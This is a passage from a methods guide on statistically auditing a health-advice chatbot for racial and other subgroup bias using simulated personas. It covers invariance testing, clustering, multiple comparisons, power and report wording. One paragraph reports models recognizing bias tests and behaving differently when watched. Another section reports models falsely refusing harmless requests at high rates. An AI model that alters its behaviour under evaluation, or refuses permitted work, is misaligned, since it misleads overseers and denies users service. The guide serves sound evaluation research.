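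The method also needs a lot of data. One guideline for discovering a scale's structure recommends ten respondents per item, or at least about 300 respondents. The insurer's original 200-item test would therefore need 2,000 runs. The team collected 150 and 120 runs for the item tests, so each group would have fewer runs than items, and the usual way of fitting the model would not work. The method is much more manageable with ten criteria scored on several hundred conversations per group.

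### Freeing some of the intercepts

When item intercepts aren't equal across groups, researchers often settle for partial invariance, letting some intercepts differ and keeping the rest equal. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), a study of survey questions, says full scalar invariance is often unrealistic and uses anchor items with equal parameters to compare racial groups' average trait levels.

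The team can use modification indices to find the items to free. These estimate how much the model's chi-square would fall if one constraint were lifted (Cheung, 2025). In the example, the three tone criteria would have the largest indices. With their intercepts free, the model correctly estimates a trait difference of zero from the other seven criteria. But the raw average of the ten scores is still 0.09 higher for White personas, so the team has to report the model's estimate instead.

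Comparing groups may require only a few items that work the same way in each group. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two items per trait with equal intercepts suffice, and a simulation in which estimates stayed unbiased with up to 80% of the items unequal. Such results depend on constraining the right items to be equal across groups. Modification indices, like robust scaling, can wrongly flag the fair items as biased when most of the others share the same bias.

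### Male and female personas

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, come closest to testing invariance between two persona groups. For each of four questionnaires, they had GPT-4o mini answer as about 300 British people, roughly half men and half women, and averaged the answers over three wordings of the prompt. These personas were survey respondents, not users. The table shows the CFI as the researchers required more parameters to be equal for men and women.

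| Questionnaire | Structure | Loadings | Intercepts | Error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change (15 items) | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| Confidence with digital technology (25 items) | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (9 items) | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Anxiety about AI (13 items) | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

Cipriani and colleagues count invariance as supported for the last three. But equal intercepts failed for digital confidence, because the CFI fell by 0.021 and their own limit was 0.010. On some statements, the model's answers for male and female personas differed by more or less than their overall confidence would imply. A difference in average confidence between these personas could therefore come from a few statements.

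The two questionnaires that passed were new ones that the researchers had built by factor-analyzing simulated answers. This method favors items that fit a factor model on simulated data, so the good fit of these two questionnaires is weaker evidence that questionnaires written in the usual way would also fit.

### Simulated people against real ones

Cipriani and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with those of about 300 real people per questionnaire. For climate awareness, even a model that assumed only the same factor structure in both groups fit poorly. For digital confidence, the same structure fit both groups, but the assumption of equal loadings and intercepts did not hold. For the two new questionnaires, requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.011 and 0.007, which the researchers accept as invariance. Equal error variances did not hold in any comparison, and the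 spread of scores differed significantly between real and simulated people on every subscale.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested "digital twins", personas modeled on particular people. Each twin was a language model given information about one survey participant and asked to answer a personality questionnaire as that person. In the first of two experiments, the participants came from a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Four models played the twins under seven conditions, in which the information provided ranged from demographics alone to everything in the dataset about that person.

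Zhang and Ma replaced the factor model with a network of items linked by partial correlations. They checked whether the items formed the same clusters for twins and humans, then compared each item's network loading, the total strength of its links to other items in its cluster. Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected clusters under all seven conditions, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so under only one. No model matched the human loadings under any condition. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the twins' were often stronger.

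The second experiment used a 60-item questionnaire and 702 participants. Fewer than half of the items differed in loading, so Zhang and Ma call the result partial invariance. In both experiments, twins with fuller information predicted people's answers better, but the loadings still weren't all equal. A twin can therefore come close to someone's openness score even though twins' answers to the separate openness questions correlate with each other differently than people's answers do.

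Neither experiment tested intercepts, so neither shows whether twins and humans can be compared on average scores. Zhang and Ma left intercepts out because the twins' answers varied too little, which they argue would make such tests fail mechanically. They are only partly right, because a narrower spread in the trait leaves the intercepts unchanged, and two of Cipriani and colleagues' questionnaires passed or nearly passed despite unequal spreads. Intercepts can differ, however, if a model compresses its answers toward the middle of the scale. If it halves the distance of every answer from the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale, a statement that people rate 4.6 on average falls to 3.8, while one they rate 3.0 stays the same. If a test fails because of this difference, that is a good reason not to compare the averages.

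*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at an education research conference in April 2026, compared item-level results instead. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered the CES-D, a common depression questionnaire, as personas from different demographic groups. The study used an item response model to test each question for differential item functioning (DIF). Some questions worked differently for male and female personas, but the pattern did not match that in human data.

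In *Gender- and age-bias in CES-D when measuring depression in China*, Zhu and Chiu analyzed answers from 34,762 people and found gender DIF on only one item, about crying. Further analysis in the persona study suggested that its item-level differences may come more from sampling variance than from the wording of the questions. If so, the mismatch is unsurprising, because chance differences in simulated answers would not be expected to match those found among people.

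### Whether invariance matters for models

Sühr and colleagues argue that scores from two populations are comparable only if invariance holds, and in their paper's title they urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. Their example is a personality item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in answers. Over 100 repetitions with GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%.

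A questionnaire can fail in this way and still look reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. This moved scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The factor model fit poorly even where the usual measure of internal consistency looked acceptable.

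*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replies that factor models often fail among humans too. It cites a study in which the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries. A language model could pass only by resembling one human population more closely than human populations resemble each other. The paper calls the use of factor analysis to judge a model's ability "both trivial and irrelevant". It compares the method to a microscope and says the field needs a telescope to see whether simulations are improving. Zhang and Ma's second experiment supports the point about humans, since the real participants' answers did not form five clean clusters either.

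Both papers are mainly about models that answer as people. The insurer is comparing two persona groups that talk to the same chatbot, which affects how far each paper's argument applies here.

Sühr and colleagues' concern about moving a test from humans to machines mostly doesn't apply here, because the insurer wrote its criteria for chatbot replies. And because the team assigned the personas, the difference in average scores is the effect of the persona on the score, whether or not invariance holds. But the insurer wants to know whether the advice is safer, and that conclusion does require invariance. In the example with the tone criteria, White names would raise the score by 0.09 without bringing safer advice. Passing an invariance test still wouldn't prove that the advice was safer, because the test wouldn't detect a constant shift across all the criteria.

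Bai and colleagues' point about human populations is less persuasive here. People in different countries often answer translated questions and lead different lives, whereas the insurer's two groups share a language, a chatbot, a judge and a set of scenarios. Invariance should therefore be easier to achieve, and if it failed, the team would have particular criteria to examine. The fact that invariance often fails among humans also doesn't make the affected comparisons sound.

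The paper's argument is stronger for simulators. The insurer needs Black and White personas that disclose symptoms and push back about as often as real users do. Testing a questionnaire for invariance wouldn't show whether the personas do this, whatever the result. The paper's own measures don't show it either. Five invented people each took the same personality test 300 times, and fuller profiles produced more consistent scores, but a simulator can portray a group consistently and still be inaccurate.

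Neither side solves the problem of testing a single chatbot, whose repeated runs differ too little in the trait to reveal the loadings. In the GPT-4 example, 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped because the answers never varied. The insurer can avoid this by treating each conversation as a case, since advice about chest pain and advice about a rash may differ in safety. The loadings then describe how the criteria vary together across topics, but the team would need to test many chatbots to learn whether the same criteria separate a safe chatbot from an unsafe one.

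## Chance, dependence and repeated testing

Some of the insurer's gap of 0.4 may be due to chance. The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary if the team repeated the test, and the 95% margin of error is about twice as large. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that responses are independent. In a persona test, many responses share a name, a question or a model, so the formula can make a gap look much more certain than it is.

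### What counts as one observation

Suppose the team collects 100 responses for its Black personas by using five names 20 times each. If the chatbot reacts to something else about a name, such as the social class it suggests, all 20 responses with that name shift together. The design effect measures what this costs. With $m$ responses per name and a correlation of $\rho$ between responses that share a name, it is

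$$
1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9
$$

The 100 responses carry about as much information as 100 / 2.9 ≈ 34 independent ones. Running the same five names more often hardly helps, because five names can never provide more information than 5 / 0.1 = 50 independent responses. Using a hundred names once each would provide as much information as 100 independent responses.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and real values vary. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. They used 40 names, and the choice of name within a group made almost no difference to the ratings.

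Names mattered more in one of the models tested in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). Young and Matthews gave models descriptions of patients in pain, changed only the patient's race and sex, and compared every other group with White men. When names signaled race and sex, Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups' pain an average of 0.133 points higher than that of a White man named Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than that of a White man named Todd Walsh. A team that used only Greg Baker to represent White men might have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower than other patients' pain.

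Questions are usually a bigger source of dependence than names. In Young and Matthews's first study, the medical case explained 86% to 100% of the variance in pain ratings, so several answers to the same case were nearly identical. Each comparison used 30 or 60 pairs of responses but only six cases. If the case is the unit of analysis, each of the six average differences can be positive or negative, which gives 64 patterns. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/64, or 0.031, so no gap, however large, could have been significant after correction for seven comparisons. Young and Matthews therefore relied mainly on a second study with 50 published cases.

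### Pairs, clusters and random effects

Shared questions can also make a comparison more precise. The insurer asks every item under both kinds of name, so an item that is hard for everyone lowers both scores and drops out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a paired difference over $n$ questions as

$$
\text{Var}(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(y_A) + \text{Var}(y_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(y_A, y_B)}{n}
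$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the two scores for an item correlate at 0.8. Analyzing the groups as independent samples gives the 0.4 gap a margin of error of ±0.24. Pairing the scores by item reduces it to ±0.11.

Pairing requires both groups to receive the same items. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, a scheduling error gave Black names weaker job applications than White names, and Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. On applications given to both groups, the difference was 0.01.

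Pairing by item doesn't solve the problem of shared names. Suppose average scores differ between names of the same group with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five names per group, the insurer's margin grows from ±0.11 to about ±0.27. Ten times as many items would only bring it down to ±0.25, while 40 names per group would bring it down to ±0.14. (With so few names, the ±0.27 is itself slightly too small.)

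Clustered standard errors account for dependence by treating each cluster of related responses as one unit. In the simplest version, the team calculates one gap per cluster and measures how much those gaps vary. Miller found that the clustered error can be much larger than the usual one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. A bootstrap can also account for dependence by resampling whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

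A mixed model can handle items, names and templates (the wordings around the question) together. Let $G$ be 1 for Black personas and 0 for White ones. The score for item $i$, name $j$ and template $t$ is

$$
y_{ijt} = \mu + (\beta + b_i + c_t)\,G + u_i + v_j + w_t + e_{ijt}
$$

The average gap is $\beta$. The random effects $u_i$, $v_j$ and $w_t$ let some items, names and templates score higher than others, while $b_i$ and $c_t$ let the gap vary by item and by template.

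Many analyses include $u_i$ but leave out $b_i$. Suppose the insurer runs each item ten times per group, the true gap has a standard deviation of 0.6 across items, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5. Without $b_i$, the standard error comes out at about 0.018, because the model treats ten runs of one item as evidence from ten items. The correct figure for new items is 0.045.

Leaving out the random effect for question can make comparisons less precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. With a random effect for subject but none for question, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130.

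The choice of random effects also determines how far the result generalizes.

| Sources of variation in the standard error | What the gap then describes |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | These items, names and templates |
| Runs and items | Similar questions, with these names and templates |
| Runs, items and names | Similar questions and similar names |
| Runs, items, names and templates | Other wordings of the prompt as well |

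*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. Persona studies often draw broader conclusions than their analyses support. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), a study of how user profiles in a model's memory affect its emotional reasoning, describes random effects for questions. These support claims about similar questions, but not about other ways of writing the same persona. Agreement between repeated runs supports even less. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that such agreement generalizes only to the same prompt and model.

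Adding items can make an analysis more misleading if it ignores other sources of variation, such as the choice of prompt and judge. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals shrank as the number of items grew, but the variation from prompt and judge stayed the same, so the intervals contained the true value less often. In the safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

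A claim about a class of models needs to be tested on many models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on 116 harmful requests. The difference in refusals between the two countries' models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for others. But 24% of the 70 possible ways to assign the country labels produced a result at least as large, and dropping two of the American models changed the estimate to −0.9 points. Even thousands more requests would not have fixed this uncertainty, because the sample would still have contained only eight models.

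### Forty-five comparisons among ten groups

Comparing every pair of ten groups gives the insurer 45 comparisons. If the chatbot treats everyone equally, a test at the 5% level will flag an average of $45 \times 0.05 = 2.25$ of them. The chance of at least one false positive would be 90% if the comparisons were independent, but it is closer to 60% because each group appears in nine of them. Mandujano Reyes found the same kind of reduction in a simulation with four equally good models. The six uncorrected comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

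Family-wise methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 45 and counts only p-values below 0.0011 as significant. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported gaps that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k \times 0.05/45$, then accepts the gaps with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0012, 0.002 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first gap, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all four.

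If the insurer plans to state publicly that its chatbot disadvantages a particular group, it should use family-wise control, because even one false statement would be harmful. False discovery control is better for choosing which gaps to retest, because a few false leads do little harm and missing a real gap is worse.

Either correction has to cover every comparison the team made. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to all pairs of models so that users can't correct only for the pairs they choose to report.

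In Young and Matthews's second study, the number of significant results depended on which tests were corrected together. Of its 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none survived false discovery control across the whole study. Six survived Holm correction within sets of seven. There were 102 such sets on the 50 published cases, so about five could contain a false positive by chance, and the six results came from five sets. All six involved higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients, a more consistent pattern than chance would usually produce. But four of them came from a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The results are a good reason to test that model again, but they are not yet strong evidence of bias.

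### How many responses a small gap takes

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. For two unsafe rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent responses needed per group is approximately

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}
$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. To tell rates of 10% and 12% apart, the team needs about 3,800 responses per group. With 200 per group, it would detect the difference only about 10% of the time.

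If dependence between responses produces a design effect of 2.9, the team would need about 11,000 responses per group. Collecting more responses from the same five names would never be enough, because the team would need more than 380 names per group. This is a good reason to measure the correlation in a small pilot first.

Pairing, or asking each item under both names, reduces the number of items needed. Suppose 4% of items get an unsafe answer only with the Black name and 2% only with the White name. The gap is still 2 points, but about 1,200 items are enough to detect it, provided that differences among names within each group are negligible.

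Repeating each question reduces the variance of a model's average score, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, just to get steadier results, because this can change the average score and make scores vary more from question to question. The insurer should test at the temperature its customers will use.

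### Groups defined by several attributes

A chatbot might treat Black people and women fairly on average but treat Black women badly. Finding such patterns requires intersectional groups, which combine attributes. Five racial groups, three genders and four age bands make 60 groups and 1,770 pairs. If no real differences existed, testing every pair at the 5% level without correction would be expected to produce about 89 false positives.

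Each group also has less data. If the team collects 6,000 responses, it has 1,200 for each racial group but only 100 for each combination, so the margins of error for combinations are about 3.5 times as wide. Telling rates of 10% and 12% apart with a Bonferroni correction for all 1,770 pairs would take about 12,400 responses per group, or roughly 740,000 in total. With four equal groups, testing whether the racial gap is larger for women than for men takes four times as much data as finding an overall racial gap of the same size.

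Some researchers reduce the number of combinations they test. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how often models refused to write harmful text about 41 groups. The groups were the targets of the requests, not the users. They then built 24 intersectional groups from those with the highest and lowest refusal rates. This method would miss a combination with an unusual refusal rate if each of its parts had an average one.

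Overlapping groups create two further problems for DIF tests. *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) studied both with 1,000 simulated test-takers. It ran Mantel–Haenszel tests on one item, comparing Black with White test-takers, low-income with high-income test-takers, and low-income Black with high-income White test-takers. The first problem is that the same people appear in several comparisons, so the results are not independent. Bonferroni still limits false positives, but it is stricter than necessary, so it misses more real DIF. An and Kim call the second problem signal interference. When an item favored people with high incomes and most of those people were White, the test for race flagged it too.

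Their solution is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates what the tests would find if there were no DIF. The analyst fits a model without DIF and uses it to generate new answers to the item many times, leaving everyone's group and other answers unchanged. The analyst then runs all three tests on each simulated dataset and records the smallest p-value. If 3% of these are below the smallest p-value in the real data, the corrected p-value is 0.03. The simulated tests overlap as the real ones do, so the correction is no stricter than it needs to be.

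To deal with signal interference, the analyst builds the income effect into the simulations and checks whether the result for race is larger than income alone would produce. An and Kim warn that the analyst must decide in advance which attribute to treat as the real source. If both matter, the analyst will attribute part of the other attribute's effect to the chosen one.

The insurer can avoid some of this by giving every combination of race and income the same number of runs, so that the Black personas aren't poorer on average. But race and income may still be linked if the chatbot infers a low income from certain names used to signal race. The comparisons would also still share runs, so the bootstrap would remain useful for correcting the p-values.

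### When a test finds no gap

Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant gender difference in GPT-4o's refusals, with a p-value of 0.087, and described this as the only case in their study without refusal bias. But a p-value above 0.05 can't show that bias is absent. The gap may be tiny, or the test may have been too imprecise to detect it.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The team chooses a margin, such as 3 percentage points, then tests whether the gap is above −3 and whether it is below +3. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

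| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.0 | −3.9 to 5.9 | No | No |
| 1 point | 0.8 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | Yes |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that a gap can be real and still smaller than the margin. For example, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused political requests set in a fictional place 4.5 points more often than the same requests set in a foreign country. The difference was significant in their regression, but it also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

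The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. In Young and Matthews's second study, all 238 differences in pain ratings on the published cases were equivalent to zero within half a point on the 10-point scale, and 237 were equivalent within a quarter of a point. For differences in how often models offered an opioid, 229 of 238 passed with a margin of 10 percentage points, but only 170 passed with a margin of 5 points. Nine of the 17 model configurations offered opioids to White men at least 95% of the time, which left little room for any other group to receive them more often.

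Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study of charitable aid. Models in that study had rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher than White applicants, and the new audit ruled out a difference that large in hiring, with a bound of 0.084. They also added artificial disparities to the urgent care rankings to test whether the analysis would detect them. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a disparity of 0.10, close to the sizes in dispute, was too uncertain to exclude zero.

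Researchers sometimes compare the effect of changing the persona with that of repeating the same prompt, as *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* did with CVs. Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the identical prompt. But comparing how often answers change can miss a large gap between groups. Suppose a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor 50% of the time with White names and 70% with Black names. Two answers with the same White name differ half the time, and so do one answer with a White name and one with a Black name. Testers should therefore also compare the average answers for each group.

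### Fifteen personas and sixteen models

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of personas from the effects of other test choices. They measured false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. The 15 personas covered gender, race, religion and disability, and the 16 open models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. The nine prompt wordings combined three phrasings with three degrees of insistence on a direct answer.

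Testing every combination would have been expensive, so the researchers gave each text ten randomly chosen pairings of persona and wording. This produced about 127,000 prompts per model and two million responses in all.

The researchers ranked model choice as the most important factor, followed by task, persona and wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never refused. Averaged over models, the refusal rate was 1.4% for the sentence task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. The researchers conclude that earlier work may have overestimated persona effects, and that other factors might explain them.

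Their own regression shows large differences for some groups. Relative to the atheist persona, the coefficients were 2.62 for the Black persona and 2.18 for the White persona, or about 14 and 9 times the odds of a refusal. The odds for the Black persona were about 1.6 times those for the White persona, which suggests that much of the effect comes from mentioning race at all. The wording coefficients ranged from −0.46 to −1.97 relative to the first wording. The largest exceeded, in magnitude, the coefficient of every persona except the Black and White ones, which is hard to reconcile with wording's last place in the ranking.

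Unlike the coefficients, the ranking describes how much each choice contributes to variation across this particular set of models. Six of them refused less than 1% of the offensiveness prompts, so personas could hardly matter there, while both Llama 2 models refused more than 75%. Such extremes will make model choice look dominant. But the insurer will use one chatbot, and its customers will experience whatever gap that chatbot has. The study is good evidence against generalizing a persona effect from one model to others, but it doesn't show that the effects are small where they occur.

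The significance tests add little. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe no clustering or random effects, although each text appears about 160 times across the models. With two million responses, even a coefficient of −0.06, for the difference between the man and atheist personas, was significant at the 1% level. Each group also had only one label, such as "a Black person", so the study can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that phrase.

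The study's refusal counts also provide little evidence about unequal service, because the prompts asked how a person from the group would classify a text, which makes the persona a rater rather than the user.

The other problem is the keyword rule for detecting refusals, which counted any reply that opened with "no," as a refusal. Some prompts asked whether such a person *would* classify the text as one label or another, so a model that answered "No, they would not find this offensive" had done the task but was counted as refusing. The regression results are consistent with this kind of miscounting. Among the three wordings that left the form of the answer open, the two phrased as such questions had the highest odds of a refusal. The third, which began with a statement, had about a fifth of the odds of the first. When the prompt demanded only a label, the question forms no longer stood out.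 Nobody checked the rule against human judgments, so the number of real answers counted as refusals is unknown and could differ between personas.

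## Testing a subgroup claim from start to finish

The checks on a persona test work best in a fixed order, because early decisions determine what the later results can support. For example, a team that waits until it has seen the results to decide how large a gap must be to matter can pick whichever threshold suits it.

| Step | What it rules out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the users it covers | Testing one claim and reporting another | Discussion time |
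| 2. Fix the smallest gap that matters | Calling a trivial gap important, or an imprecise result "no bias" | Agreement between clinicians, lawyers and managers |
| 3. Cross several cues with several judges | A gap that depends on one label, name list or judge | Model calls |
| 4. Compare the simulated users' messages | A gap that the simulator created | Reading time and some reruns |
| 5. Validate the judge within each group | Judge errors that differ between groups | Human labels, often the largest expense |
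| 6. Estimate the gap with its uncertainty | Chance, including the luck of which names and items the team chose | More names and items |
| 7. Look for differential item functioning (DIF) | An average that hides a fault in a few topics | More runs and expert review |
| 8. Confirm on new items and, where possible, real users | A lucky find, or a result that holds only for invented users | New items, recruitment and consent |

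### Before the first run

"The chatbot is biased against Black users" is too vague to test, so the insurer could instead write, "When the chatbot's memory states that an American customer is Black, it gives unsafe health advice more often than when the memory states that the customer is White." To test this, the team changes only the race label. Whether Black customers get worse advice is a separate claim, and testing it requires data on what those customers ask and how they write.

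The team has to choose the smallest gap that matters, because the fairness literature has no universally accepted threshold for calling a model unfair (*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, 2026). One option is to set the limit by the severity of the harm. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) sorts nine areas of use into three tiers, so that a biased decision in surgery counts for more than a biased style in a summary. The insurer might accept a gap of at most 1 percentage point in advice that could kill someone and 5 points in condescending replies. Testing for a gap half as large takes about four times as many responses, so the choice of limit also determines much of the budget.

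Members of the public can help rank the topics. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which AI agents playing different demographic roles had made different choices, and asked them which case in each pair deserved review first. The participants gave more weight to high stakes and broad relevance than to the size of the gap. But some accepted a difference because it matched a stereotype they held, so a panel like this shouldn't decide which gaps are acceptable.

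The team should also set aside some items, say 50 of its 200, for the last step. It can then search the other 150 freely and still have a fair test left.

### Running the comparison

With 150 items, two groups, three cues and ten versions of each cue, the team needs 9,000 conversations. A second judge would add 9,000 scores but no new conversations, because it can score the saved transcripts. A second simulator would double the number of conversations.

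The extra work of testing more cues is easy to justify. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues counted how often the choice of cue changed the result in an updated version of their study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An individual cue gave a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a team that tests only one cue can't see that the results differ. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues instead of one pooled figure.

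At least one version of the test should look like ordinary use, because a chatbot that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with customers. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several applications that were identical except for the names, every comparison ended in a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That share fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality.

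The judge should score each reply without seeing the persona, unless good advice depends on it. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) instead uses a prompt that tells the judge that candidate A belongs to a privileged group and candidate B to a marginalized one, then asks which candidate the model favored. The paper concedes that these labels could prime the judge, but argues that they don't change which candidate the response favors. A safer design would have the judge record only "A", "B" or "same" and the researchers add the groups afterwards.

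The team compares the simulated users' message length, the turn at which each persona mentions the main symptom, and how often each persona pushes back. The team then reruns a sample of conversations with identical follow-up messages for both groups. If the gap disappears, the simulator's messages caused it.

People then label a random sample of replies from each group, without seeing the personas, and the team uses these labels to correct the judge. At five minutes per transcript, labeling 400 transcripts from each of two groups takes about 67 hours.

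### Estimating and confirming the gap

The margin of error has to reflect the number of names and items as well as the number of responses. The team also has to compare the gap with the right kind of noise. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, describe a mistake in their own earlier draft. They had divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups by the typical difference between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But six random numbers spread further apart than two do. If $R_k$ is the range of $k$ random draws from a normal distribution, then

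$$
\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]} \approx \frac{2.53}{1.13} \approx 2.25
$$

so a ratio of 2.25 is what they should have expected if the names had no effect at all. The remedy is to compare six groups with six repeated runs.

The team can also plant a disparity, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. It could turn 5 in every 100 replies to Black personas from safe to unsafe and check that its estimate rises by about 5 points. This tests the judge and the statistics, though not the cue or the simulator.

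DIF tests then show whether the gap is concentrated in a few topics, and the team reads the transcripts for the items they flag.

To confirm a subgroup claim, the team repeats the analysis on the reserved items, following a plan it wrote in advance. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) did something similar for advice on salary negotiation. In its first study, users stated their gender. Its second, a preregistered test with 80,000 queries, used names to indicate gender, but it also replaced open-ended questions with a ranking task. When a confirmation changes both the cue and the task, either change could explain a different result.

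Real conversations can show whether the result holds outside invented scenarios. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) looked for bias linked to users' names in real chats, because ChatGPT can store a name in its memory. Using real chats removes the doubt about invented requests, but the study still covers only what a name conveys.

### What a report may say

The table matches common results with the strongest sentence each one supports. The figures are invented.

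| Pattern | Reading | Strongest permitted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A gap under one cue only | The chatbot reacts to that cue, perhaps to something in it other than race | "Stating that the user was Black raised the rate of unsafe advice by 4 points. We found no such increase with names." |
| A gap that vanishes when the judge is blinded | The judge reacted to the persona, unless it needed that information to score correctly | "Our judge scored the same replies differently depending on the user's stated race." |
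| A gap that vanishes when both groups send the same follow-up messages | The simulator wrote the two groups differently, and real users may or may not differ in the same way | "The chatbot gave less safe advice in response to the messages our simulator wrote for Black personas." |
| A gap in a few items | A fault in those topics, once the team has ruled out faulty wording and scoring | "The chatbot's advice about painkillers was less safe for Black personas." |
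| A gap in all items that survives every change | A general difference in how the chatbot treats the personas | "This chatbot gave Black personas less safe health advice than White ones under every cue we tried." |
| No gap, with a narrow interval | Any gap is too small to matter by the team's own limit | "Under these cues, any gap is smaller than 3 points." |
| No gap, with a wide interval | The test was too imprecise | "We detected no difference, but we can't rule out a gap of 7 points." |
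| A gap among real users but none when only the cue changes | Topics, wording or medical needs may lead to unequal outcomes | "Black customers received less safe advice. We have not shown that the chatbot responded to their race." |

Young and Matthews word their null results this way. Their first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so they describe the result as no detected difference and "not proof of none". Vohra and Ravikiran also warn readers not to treat their null results as a fairness certificate.

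### An invented case

Suppose the insurer's team counts unsafe replies and has decided that a gap of 3 points or more would matter. It gives both groups identical follow-up messages, so the simulator can't cause a difference. When the memory includes "User is Black" or "User is White", the judge finds a rate of unsafe replies 6 points higher for Black personas. When the judge scores the same replies without seeing the label, the gap is 4 points.

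People then label 400 transcripts per group. They find 44 unsafe replies to Black personas (11%) and 32 to White ones (8%), a gap of 3 points. The 95% interval is

$$
3 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89 + 0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} \approx 3 \pm 4
$$

or about −1 to 7. With names and chat histories instead of labels, the gap is only 0.5 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 1.5.

These results don't support the claim that the model discriminates. The human labels are compatible with no gap, and the gap appeared under only one of three cues. Most customers never tell the chatbot their race, so the results from names and chat histories probably better reflect how it treats them.

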